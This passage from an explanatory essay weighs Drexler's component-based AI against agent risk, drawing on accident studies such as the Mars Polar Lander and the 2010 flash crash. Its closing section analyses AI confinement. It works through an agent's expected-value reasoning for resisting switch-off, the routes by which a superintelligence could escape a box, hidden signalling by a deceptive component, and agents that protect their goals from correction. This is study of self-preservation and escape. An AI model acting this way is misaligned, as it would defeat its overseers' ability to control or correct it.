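Faster research could shorten the preparation period further. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If speed-ups multiply, AI alone makes progress about 2^0.8, or 1.7, times as fast. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. But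 METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Suppose that services reach the level Drexler hopes for when agents are still two years of research away at the old pace. If the services double that pace, people have one year to prepare instead of two. They may lose nothing by this if their defences are software, because AI can speed up that work as well, but they have only half as long to put in place any new laws, treaties or factories their defences require.

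### Which risk to work on

Ngo also drew a conclusion about what safety researchers should do, though he was less confident of it than of his other claims. He argued that it is generally easier to reduce the absolute probability of a disaster when the disaster is likely to begin with. His example compares a risk of 50 per cent with a risk of 5 per cent:

50% × 0.1 = 5 percentage points

5% × 0.9 = 4.5 percentage points

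Removing a tenth of the large risk therefore does more good than removing nine tenths of the small one. Ngo chose these figures to illustrate the point, not to estimate the danger from agents and services.

Ngo allowed an exception if work on services turned out to be significantly more tractable, which Drexler claims for at least one kind of failure. Suppose the agent risk is 50 points and the service risk is 5, and a year of research could remove either a fraction *f*ₐ of the agent risk or a fraction *f*ₛ of the service risk. Work on services does more good only if 5 × *f*ₛ is greater than 50 × *f*ₐ, so *f*ₛ must be more than ten times *f*ₐ. In Ngo's example it is nine times as large, which isn't quite enough. If a year of work could remove more than a tenth of the agent risk, no amount of progress on services could match it, because that would be more than the entire service risk. Even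 if Drexler is right that the component problem is easier, Ngo could still be right that researchers should work on the agent problem.

The case for working on agents looks even stronger if the two risks are independent and humanity has to survive both. With an agent risk of 50 per cent and a service risk of 5 per cent, the chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5 per cent. Cutting the agent risk to 45 per cent raises that chance by 4.75 percentage points. Cutting the service risk to 0.5 per cent raises it by only 2.25 points, because an agent still causes a catastrophe in half of all cases.

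Ngo's conclusion also assumes that both kinds of superintelligence exist, which favours work on agents. If there were only an even chance that anyone would build the agent, its risk would fall to 25 per cent, and removing a tenth of that risk would lower it by 2.5 percentage points. Ngo thought that people would build such agents once the technology allowed it, because he didn't trust governments and companies to coordinate well enough to stop them.

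Ngo also treats the two kinds of research as separate, but Drexler hopes that trustworthy services will help people detect and restrain dangerous agents. If the work that cut the service risk by 4.5 points also lowered the agent risk from 50 to 49 per cent, the total gain would be about 5.5 points. That is more than the 5 points from working on agents directly, so even a little help of this kind would reverse Ngo's ranking.

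### What developers are building

Drexler's comparison matters more if developers are choosing the kind of system he prefers. In January 2026 he wrote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that compound systems, which combine several components, "have become dominant". He supports this with his own essays and a Berkeley AI Research post from February 2024, almost two years earlier. The Berkeley researchers wrote only that the best results increasingly came from compound systems.

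Even if he is right, "compound" could describe a general model with a search engine and a calculator, fifty copies of one model that take orders from a fifty-first, or the probe staff's system of separate designers, critics and simulators. A system with many parts may still have unbounded tasks, or carry out plans that no person has approved. Drexler says that today's "agentic" systems organise work on particular tasks and do not pursue goals of their own. He also says that orchestration, the job of assigning work to the components, has become central. If so, developers are already building early versions of the coordinator that worried Ngo.

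Developers also largely reuse the same faculties, as Ngo expected, partly because it costs less. As an invented example, suppose a company needs AI for 50 roles. Training a separate model for each at £10 million would cost £500 million. Training one general model for £300 million and adapting it to each role for £1 million would cost £350 million, and each further role would cost £1 million instead of £10 million.

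In 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, people who had followed Drexler's work argued about what general models meant for his theory. Some pointed out that all of GPT-4's copies shared the same memories and largely the same values, with no sign of rival factions, so they looked more like one agent than an economy of services. Others replied that the copies didn't coordinate or pursue long-term goals, and that each did a bounded job on request. They also expected companies to make smaller, specialised versions for tasks such as translation, since large models cost more to run.

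Both descriptions fitted GPT-4 fairly well. A system of near-identical copies can still do only bounded work, in which case it keeps that one of Drexler's protections but loses the protection of having varied components. The disagreement was mostly about what would happen when developers gave such models longer and more independent jobs.

AI research is one of those jobs. Leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Owen and Bye, who write for the research group Epoch AI, tested how well recent models could do a whole research project. The models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without having seen it. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments,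 but their best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's improvement.

This is one method, so the result is weak evidence about research in general. But METR found a similar gap in tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

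These findings are compatible with the acceleration at Anthropic, because AI systems can make research much faster by writing code and running experiments while people still supply many of the important ideas. That is close to the development process Drexler described in 2019. Companies therefore still have a commercial reason to let people choose the direction of research.

That reason could soon disappear. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) describes a workshop on automated AI research whose report predicted that human oversight would probably decline as AI systems did more of the work, and warned that faster progress would make it harder for people to notice problems and intervene. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will reach the point where a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the world's best human researchers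 without AI. A company could still require people to approve every plan, but this would slow its research, and its competitors might not accept the same delay.

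## The case that interactions among sound parts are hard to foresee

A laboratory could give every component a bounded task, freeze its weights and have people approve every plan, and still lose a probe because two sound components were incompatible. Ngo and Dai mostly worried that component systems would turn into agents or help someone build them. Safety engineers have an older worry that doesn't involve agents, which is that some accidents in power stations, aircraft and spacecraft happen even though no part has broken.

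### Normal accidents

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after several small faults combined in a way that its operators couldn't follow. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident and built a general theory on it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). By "normal" he meant that the way certain systems are built makes such accidents inevitable, even if rare.

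Perrow's theory depends on two properties. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see at the time. Coupling is tight when a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, leaving no time to step in. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in ways that people understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department can last for months without harming the others. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow thought that such systems would sooner or later have serious, unforeseen accidents, however good their parts and staff.

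Perrow also thought systems that are both complex and tightly coupled were nearly impossible to manage well, because complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and drilled responses. Adding safety devices may not help, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, apply Perrow's theory to AI and note that two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island gave conflicting readings, which confused the operators further.

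Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, reached a related conclusion by studying software. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she distinguishes reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it doesn't cause harm. An accident can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the specifications together allow an outcome nobody wanted. Software is especially prone to this. It doesn't wear out, and it follows its instructions even in situations the programmer never considered. One of Leveson's examples is a spacecraft NASA lost in 1999.

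### The Mars Polar Lander

On 3 December 1999 the Mars Polar Lander broke off contact, as planned, shortly before it entered the Martian atmosphere. Nobody heard from it again. To save money, the project had decided not to have it transmit during the descent, so investigators had only designs, code and test records to work from. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board, whose findings appear in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The board thought the descent probably went as follows:

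1. At about 1,500 metres, while still on its parachute, the lander unfolded its three legs. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the jolt of unfolding set off a brief false signal.
2. The software was already reading each sensor every 10 milliseconds. It counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown and stored that result.
3. At 40 metres, the software checked for broken sensors by looking for any that were still signalling. The false signals had ended long before, so the sensors passed.
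4. The software then used the stored result, which still indicated a touchdown, and shut down the engines.

The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second at that point. Martian gravity would have accelerated it to about 22 metres per second (√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40)) by the time it hit the ground.

A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never produce two positive readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. A signal of *d* milliseconds between those limits, starting at a random moment, has a (*d* − 10)/10 chance of producing two, so a 12-millisecond signal does so one time in five. In two tests, engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander in Mars-like conditions. The six signals lasted between 7.3 and 26.5 milliseconds, and in each test at least one would have shut down the engines.

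Each of the rules behind this had a good reason. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact or the lander might tip over. A signal from one leg was enough to stop them because the lander might come down at an angle. The software began reading the sensors early because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused problems on other missions. The check for broken sensors worked when engineers tested it with a sensor stuck on, which gave them some confidence in the software.

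Whether every component met its specification depends on which document counts as the specification. Under the requirements for the whole spacecraft, the software was not supposed to use the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but nobody copied that rule into the requirements that the programmers worked from. A second official inquiry, which SpaceNews published as *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, likewise found no software requirement to clear false signals. The programmers followed the requirements they were given, but their software broke a spacecraft requirement that they may never have seen.

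The staff had several chances to catch the problem. A leg test in June 1997 revealed the false signals, but two weeks later engineers reviewed the code without discussing them, and the specialist responsible for the sensors wasn't there. A year later, a team unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but a wiring mistake kept the signals from reaching the software. The team corrected the wiring and pushed on the feet to check that the sensors worked, but never unfolded the legs again. Shortly before the landing, a group of more than 50 senior experts listed premature engine shutdown as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them.

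An engineer finally found the fault while testing a lander for a later mission. The engineer pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later shut down. One extra line of code to clear the stored result fixed the fault. The board could not rule out other causes but had "little doubt" about this one. If it was right, the accident was very hard to foresee but very easy to prevent once somebody knew about the fault. The fault also stayed the same while people looked for it, whereas an adversary might change its behavior to avoid being found.

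### The flash crash

The lander at least had one organisation responsible for its whole design, whereas a stock market has no overall designer and its components belong to competing firms.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down more than 4 per cent because of worries about European debt. They then fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the two main US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

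At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. E-Minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

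Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and avoid holding much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then started to sell. Few other investors wanted to buy, so the high-frequency traders bought and resold the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

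The fund's program responded to the extra trading by selling faster. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute and the program's sales target for the next minute is 900. If traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 30,000, the target rises to 2,700, although no new investor has arrived to buy.

Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure partly eased, buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover.

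But problems then began in individual shares. Many firms had set their trading programs to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check the data. This was a sensible precaution for any one firm, but when many paused at once, some shares had hardly any buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to be filled, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from earlier levels.

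The exchange's pause helped to end the crash by stopping everyone in the E-Mini market together. The firms that withdrew separately made it worse, because the others kept trading without them. A developer who gives each AI component its own emergency stop could create the same problem, unless someone works out what the remaining components will do when one stops.

Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". But the parts were not all equally sound. The same fund company had earlier made a sale at least as large using human traders and programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On 6 May the new program finished in 20 minutes.

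Deliberate manipulation may also have contributed to the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-Mini market by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. Researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed, but a hostile participant can exploit a system that is able to collapse by accident.

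### Why testing the parts is not enough

Suppose the system that designs the Jupiter probe has ten components. They form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 groups of two or more. An eleventh component, such as an additional safety monitor, would add ten pairs and roughly double the number of groups, to 2,036. Even testing every group might miss a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order, as they did on the lander.

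The count exaggerates the difficulty, because most faults depend on only a few conditions at once. In 2004 Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined failures in several kinds of software and found that one or two conditions triggered most of them, and none required more than six. Testers of the probe system could therefore learn a lot from the 45 pairs and the 120 groups of three. They would learn less about a failure like the flash crash, which needed many traders acting at the same time.

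Another option is to prove that a system has some property by proving that each part has it. This works only for compositional properties, which the whole is guaranteed to have if every part does. For example, if no component can change a certain file, the system can't change it either.

Bounding each of an AI system's tasks, as Drexler proposes, does not by itself bound the system as a whole. Suppose a proposer takes an hour to design a valve and then requests a critique. The critic takes an hour to write one and then requests a new design. Both finish every task on time, but together they can go on forever. To prevent this, the staff could give the original request a budget of 100 hours and have each component pass on only the hours that are left.

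Computer security researchers found less obvious examples in the 1980s. They wanted to ensure that secret activity in a system had no effect on what users without clearance could observe, a property called noninterference. In *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (1988), Daryl McCullough showed that connecting two systems with this property could produce a system without it, as *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts.

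A simplified version of his example uses two machines that exchange secret messages. Each counts the messages it sends and receives, and eventually announces publicly whether its total is odd or even. Each also sends secret messages at random. An observer who hears "odd" from one machine therefore learns nothing about the messages other people sent it, since one extra random message would have changed the answer.

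Now connect the machines so that they send all their random messages to each other, and let people outside send secret messages only to the first. If the machines exchange *m* messages and outsiders send *e*, the totals are:

first machine: *m* + *e*

second machine: *m*

The random messages raise both totals equally, so they no longer hide anything. If one machine announces "odd" and the other "even", the observer knows that *e* is odd and that somebody sent a secret message.

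McCullough proposed a stricter property, restrictiveness, which still holds when systems that have it are connected. Designers can often get a guarantee about the combined system by requiring more of each part than it would need on its own.

A device that hides a user's input from observers may still let that user leak secrets to them. In 1990 Todd Wittbold and Dale Johnson described a device that shows a random bit (a 0 or a 1) to a user who knows a secret. The user replies with another bit, and the device publishes 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. Someone who sees only the published bit can't work out the reply. But because the user sees the random bit first, they can copy it to send a 0 or reverse it to send a 1. A device like this might pass every test with an honest AI component and still let a deceptive one send messages through the published bits.

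### Contracts between components

Engineers can do better than testing every group of components. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have used assume-guarantee reasoning. They write down what each component assumes about the rest of the system and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They then check that each assumption follows from the other components' guarantees.

On the lander, the software treated two positive readings in a row as proof of a touchdown, whenever they occurred. The sensor engineers could honestly have guaranteed this only for the period after the legs had finished unfolding. Anyone who compared the two statements would have seen the gap without having to build or test anything. If the software discards all earlier readings at 40 metres, the weaker guarantee is enough. The argument then has a simple form:

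- After the legs have unfolded, working sensors give two positive readings in a row only on contact.
- If that is true, the software keeps the engines running until contact.
- Together, therefore, the sensors and software keep the engines running until contact.

Two components can even rely on each other. Suppose the Jupiter probe's fuel valve won't stick as long as the pressure has stayed below 20 bar, and a heater keeps the pressure below 20 bar as long as the valve hasn't stuck. Although this looks circular, neither component can be the first to fail if both conditions hold at launch and each component's behaviour in the next second depends only on what has happened so far. The same reasoning doesn't work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If two components each guarantee to send a file after receiving the other's, both can meet their guarantees by waiting forever.

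With ten components, the staff need to write ten contracts and compare at most 45 pairs, instead of examining 1,013 groups. The components also don't need to be perfect. If each one breaks its contract in at most 1 job in 1,000, then at most 10 jobs in 1,000 involve a broken contract. Unlike the earlier calculation about twenty critics, this limit holds even if the components tend to fail together.

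This is good evidence for Drexler's claim. The work grows far more slowly than the number of possible interactions, and the staff can keep using a contract as long as the component stays the same. An agent that rewrites itself could invalidate the contract with each rewrite.

But people can write down only the conditions they have thought of. The sensor engineers knew about the false signals, but nobody realised that the programmers needed to know too. Useful contracts are also hard to write for a large language model. Developers can use ordinary software to limit its budget, its access to files and the form of its messages. However, they cannot prove that a model used as a critic will report every serious flaw, and tests on old designs may not cover what the other components send it.

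### Networks of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, describes three ways that systems of many AI agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination can occur even when all the agents have the same goal. Suppose one company trains its self-driving cars to pull left for an ambulance, and another trains its cars to pull right. Either rule works if all cars follow it, but a mixture could block the road.

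Miscoordination is closest to what happened on the lander. Conflict and collusion are harder to classify because they can involve systems that work against one another or against their operators. Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that raise the risk, including selection pressures, unstable dynamics and "emergent agency", in which a group of agents behaves like a single agent. Drexler raised the same concern about coupled services in 2019.

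Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) that it may not matter much which agents are involved. He described processes that would continue even if any participant were replaced, because the replacement would face the same pressures. In one of his stories, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and gradually use up resources that people need to survive. A company that held back would lose business to the rest.

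Something similar could happen on a small scale in the probe project. If the staff notice that a proposer keeps copying the faulty valve, they can replace the proposer. But if they train its successor on the same approvals from the same critics, it will probably learn to copy from the library too. To prevent that, the staff would have to change how they score designs. A laboratory can do this fairly easily, whereas in an economy no single group sets the scores.

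Paul Christiano objected that the AI systems in Critch's stories must already be failing their owners. If the systems served their owners, he thought, the owners would notice the danger and use the systems to avoid it. This is plausible when owners suffer from the damage themselves and can reach an agreement with their rivals. It is less convincing when every owner would like all the companies to slow down but loses money by going first, as overfishing and arms races illustrate.

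*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, suggests that general intelligence may first appear in a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but individually lack it. Companies can do things that none of their employees could do alone, and markets combine what many traders know into a price. A group of AI agents that hire one another could similarly have abilities that no single agent has.

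Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a source for the idea of distributed general intelligence. Drexler finds it reassuring that no single machine needs every ability. Tomašev and colleagues emphasise instead that most safety methods assume a single powerful system, so developers who test agents one at a time might not notice when a network acquires abilities that would alarm them in a single model. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up their argument and calls for monitoring networks for such abilities, because checking every agent does not fully assure the safety of the whole.

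Tomašev and colleagues propose to keep groups of agents in controlled markets that are partly or wholly closed off from the human economy, which is a form of confinement for a component system. Patchwork general intelligence is still a hypothesis, but if it is correct, a team working on a large enough network might have to solve both of the problems Drexler compares.

### Organisations that avoid accidents

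Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers disputed Perrow's pessimism. They studied operations such as air traffic control and the flight decks of US aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. These high-reliability organisations put safety first, train constantly, often in simulations, and keep backups for important functions. They also seem to avoid Perrow's dilemma about control. People on the spot make decisions, but they share training and goals, so their decisions fit together.

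Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Samir Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two views by considering time. A well-run organisation can avoid accidents for years, but its good record then makes people complacent, and they adopt shortcuts that work well enough on ordinary days. When an emergency requires everyone to act together, their habits no longer match the written procedures. Shrivastava and colleagues also observe that an inevitable accident may not matter in practice if it takes long enough to happen. A system with a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident each year has only about a 2 per cent chance of having one in 20 years.

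Other critics, such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, found Perrow's categories too vague to test. After an accident, almost any system can look complex and tightly coupled. The theory is more useful for identifying designs that deserve suspicion than for predicting accidents.

Stable AI components don't become complacent the way people do. Williams and Yampolskiy give an example of unstable components from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers began to replace fixed controllers with adaptive ones, which adjusted themselves to the machinery they ran. Some worked perfectly for a long time and then suddenly began to oscillate. During quiet periods they had received too little varied information, and their settings had slowly drifted from the correct values. Fixed controllers such as thermostats didn't have this problem, which supports Drexler's preference for components that don't change in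 use.

The people around the components can still become complacent, and AI systems may act too quickly for skilled staff to help. During the flash crash, some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares.

Designers can loosen the coupling by adding slack. The probe staff could hold each approved design for a week before adding it to the library, keep several separate libraries, and allow only one probe to use a new type of valve until it has flown. These measures take time or money, though the five-second halt in the E-Mini market suggests that very little slack may be enough when the process is fast. Slack helps less when evidence arrives late, because the staff may have years to remove the copied valve but no reason to do so until it fails on the way to Jupiter.

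### Small failures before large ones

Drexler gives a more general reason for optimism in section 35 of his 2019 report, where he argues that large failures rarely come before smaller ones of the same kind. Small aircraft crashed before large aircraft did, and physicists produced low-power nuclear chain reactions before nuclear explosions. In AI, programs misread handwritten digits before vision systems made mistakes in self-driving cars. Developers pay close attention to unexpected results, so by the time they build very powerful systems they should know what kinds of surprises to expect.

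Tightly coupled systems are a difficult test for this argument, because the size of a failure may depend very little on the size of its cause. Suppose that each sale in a falling market triggers *g* further sales on average. A single sale then leads to a total of

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

sales, as long as *g* is less than 1. The total is 2 if *g* is 0.5, 10 if *g* is 0.9, and 100 if *g* is 0.99. Once *g* reaches 1, the sales continue until something outside the process stops them.

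Drexler is right if *g* rises slowly over several years, because traders see disturbances double in size, then grow tenfold, and have time to react. But *g* can also jump within an afternoon when buyers become nervous and leave. The traders' experience then comes from a calm market and is of little use in the one they are in. The fund company's previous large sale may even have been falsely reassuring, because it had passed without a crash.

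Drexler's nuclear example has the same mathematics, with neutrons in place of sales. The physicists who built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 got a small chain reaction first because they approached the threshold gradually, measuring as they added each layer of material. Their success supports a narrower version of Drexler's argument, that early warnings are reliable if people control how quickly they approach the danger.

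People must also recognise a warning and respond well. On the lander project, the false signals appeared in a test more than two years before the landing, but the right people never learned of them. After the flash crash, regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Even so, researchers writing for the London School of Economics (LSE) note that a disruption in the US government bond market on 15 October 2014 revived concerns about automated trading. On 24 August 2015 the new pauses halted trading in hundreds of shares and funds, which left traders struggling to price funds whose holdings they couldn't trade.

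None of these later events was a catastrophe, and markets have kept working, so the record supports Drexler reasonably well. But people were able to survive and study these failures. If a tightly coupled system controlled weapons or power grids, its operators might not get as many chances to learn from failures.

Drexler himself warns that change could be faster than anything in the past if computers are already powerful enough to run broadly superhuman AI when someone writes the right software. He thinks informed caution could still make surprises avoidable, and he calls for studies of how earlier technologies surprised their developers.

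Developers can also produce small failures on purpose. After the loss of the lander, the JPL board recommended feeding faults into flight software in a simulator to search for hidden flaws. The probe staff could likewise add a few designs with known defects to the library and count how many approvals each one received before a critic objected. If the number rose from month to month, the staff would know that the critics were approving familiar designs too readily, even if they did not know about the faulty valve.

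## How hard it is to confine a self-modifying adversary

A confined agent may work against the people who examine it, unlike the faulty software on the Mars Polar Lander. Drexler considers such opposition harder to deal with than accidents in a system of stable components. How much harder depends partly on what people can prove about the agent in advance and whether it has any reason to escape.

### Motive, means and channels

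Instrumental convergence gives many agents a reason to seek power, because power makes almost any goal easier to achieve. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe the idea this way in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* and trace it to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They add that an agent trained on rewards has a further motive, since it would get the most reward by controlling the rewards itself and keeping people from interfering.

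An agent that cares about later rewards can have a strong motive to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't dislike the staff. Suppose the agent designing the Jupiter probe receives the same reward every day it runs, values each day's reward 1 per cent less than the previous day's, and expects the staff to switch it off in ten days. Those ten days are worth 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, of the value of running forever. If the agent would lose all its future rewards by trying to avoid the switch-off and failing, trying still has a higher expected value than accepting the switch-off when the chance of success is above 9.6 per cent. With one day left, the chance only has to be above 1 per cent.

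Superintelligence gives an adversary the means to find routes out of the box that the staff have overlooked. Suppose there are 200 routes and the staff have an independent 1 per cent chance of overlooking each one, so they miss two on average. If an accidental leak hits one route at random, the box has a 99 per cent chance of containing it. The box contains an adversary that can find any open route only if the staff have closed all 200, and the chance of that is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

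*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises the many defences against such an agent that Bostrom considered. Operators can limit what the agent can do by boxing it, making it depend on rewards they control, running it on poor hardware or setting tripwires that shut it down. They can also try to give it harmless motives. Bostrom discussed the weaknesses of these methods at length. For instance, an agent that works for rewards may doubt that people will provide them. He also argued that nobody could fully guarantee the safety of even a minimal communication channel.

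Operators can narrow the channel, for example by allowing only yes-or-no answers, which carry one bit each. If the agent picks one of 1,000 valve designs that other programs have produced, its choice carries about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A full set of drawings might take 80 million bits. A narrower channel leaves less room for a hidden purpose, but it also limits what the agent can contribute. An agent that only picks among existing designs is doing the job of one component in Drexler's system.

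In section 30 of his report, Drexler suggests a way to get more use out of a narrow channel. Developers who already have opaque, self-improving systems they don't trust could have them compete to write short learning programs. The developers would keep the shortest program that could still learn a wide range of test tasks, such as translation and theorem proving. The pressure to be short leaves no room for facts about the world that the program could learn later from training data, and so little room for plans. The method needs strong competition and a good measure of length and performance, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the systems that write the programs.

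### Whether the agent keeps its goals

Tests of an agent that rewrites itself can quickly go out of date, but the staff could still learn something from them if its goals stayed the same. Omohundro thought they would, because an agent that wants to win at chess can expect to win more games if its future self wants to win too, and so has a reason to protect that goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for some agents.

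In this model, the agent chooses at every step both how to act on the world and which goals or policy (the rule for choosing actions) it will have at the next step. Its choice of goals or policy depends on how it values the future.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later decisions to follow | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Either its present or its new policy | It may end up caring only about survival |
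| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | It may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Whatever policy it has by then | It resists correction |

The hedonistic agent judges future outcomes by whatever goal it will have at that point. If it can swap its goal for one that every situation satisfies completely, it does so, because no other plan could score higher. In the worst case, it then cares only about staying in that condition. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that a modification will affect its later decisions, so it has no preference between harmless changes and ruinous ones.

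The realistic agent would refuse the swap because it judges the future by its present goal, and a future self that no longer cared about chess would lose games. Everitt and colleagues prove that this protection lasts. If the current policy is the best one by the original goal, switching to a worse policy would lower the expected score, so the agent doesn't switch. The next policy is therefore also the best one by the original goal, and the same argument applies to every later step.

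This would be of limited help to the staff. The proof covers only situations that the agent reaches by following its own policy, so a later version could still behave badly in an artificial test. And if the original goal was wrong, a realistic agent will protect it from the staff as well. The staff could study the goal because it is stable, but they may not be able to change it.

The proof also assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine agents that only come close. Let *γ* be the factor by which the agent discounts each later step, and *ε* the most value that its imperfect planning can cost, as measured at the start. If a modification causes a loss of *δ* from step *t* onwards, that loss counts for only *γ*ᵗ⁻¹ × *δ* at the start. A nearly perfect plan can therefore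 include a later loss of up to

*δ* = *ε* / *γ*ᵗ⁻¹

This limit grows exponentially. If *γ* is 0.99 and each step is worth at most 1, the agent can get at most 1 / (1 − *γ*) = 100. If its initial error is 0.1, it could be losing 0.27 after 100 steps, 15 after 500, and the full 100 after roughly 690.

Tětek and colleagues found that equally flawed agents that can't modify themselves don't deteriorate in this way. If an agent plans perfectly, small errors in its knowledge of the world or of its designers' intended goals don't grow either, because it still rejects any change it judges harmful. The exponential losses are worst cases that assume the agent can change anything about itself at any time and nobody corrects it. The result supports Drexler's preference for parts that stay fixed in use and developers who correct them from outside. But developers could get the same benefit by preventing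 an agent from modifying itself.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that builds a better version of itself needs a reason to trust the new version. In 2013, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only when they can prove that the action serves their goal. They asked when such an agent could approve a successor, which could approve another, and so on. People call this the tiling problem because the desired property should repeat in each successor, like tiles across a floor.

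The difficulty arises when the successor reasons by the same rules as its maker. The agent can't predict every proof that the successor will find, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. Since they share the same rules, this is also a guarantee about the agent's own proofs. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules it out:

If a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can already prove *P*.

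A system that could prove that everything it proves is true could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can safely vouch only for a successor with weaker rules, and that successor can vouch only for one with even weaker rules.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two partial ways around this. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that each produces an endless series of agents in which every agent can justify switching on the next, and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power. The paper also considers a successor that may think but not act, which reduces the problem to an easier one. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Drexler's separation of systems that propose plans from systems that carry them out has a similar effect.

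The problem may also matter less for AI as people now build it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the field's recent successes came from statistical learning rather than logic. An agent must also assume some probabilities about its environment, so its proofs about that environment are no more reliable than statistical estimates. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into Löb's theorem when agents reason about themselves, and proposes two that don't.

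In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoning with probabilities. Their simplest proof assumes that an agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. For any plan that involves self-modification, there is then another plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. Both plans score equally well, so the agent has no reason to prefer modifying itself. But this agent works out its entire plan at once and never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't predict. A more realistic version of the proof must assume that the agent's separate decisions fit together well, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

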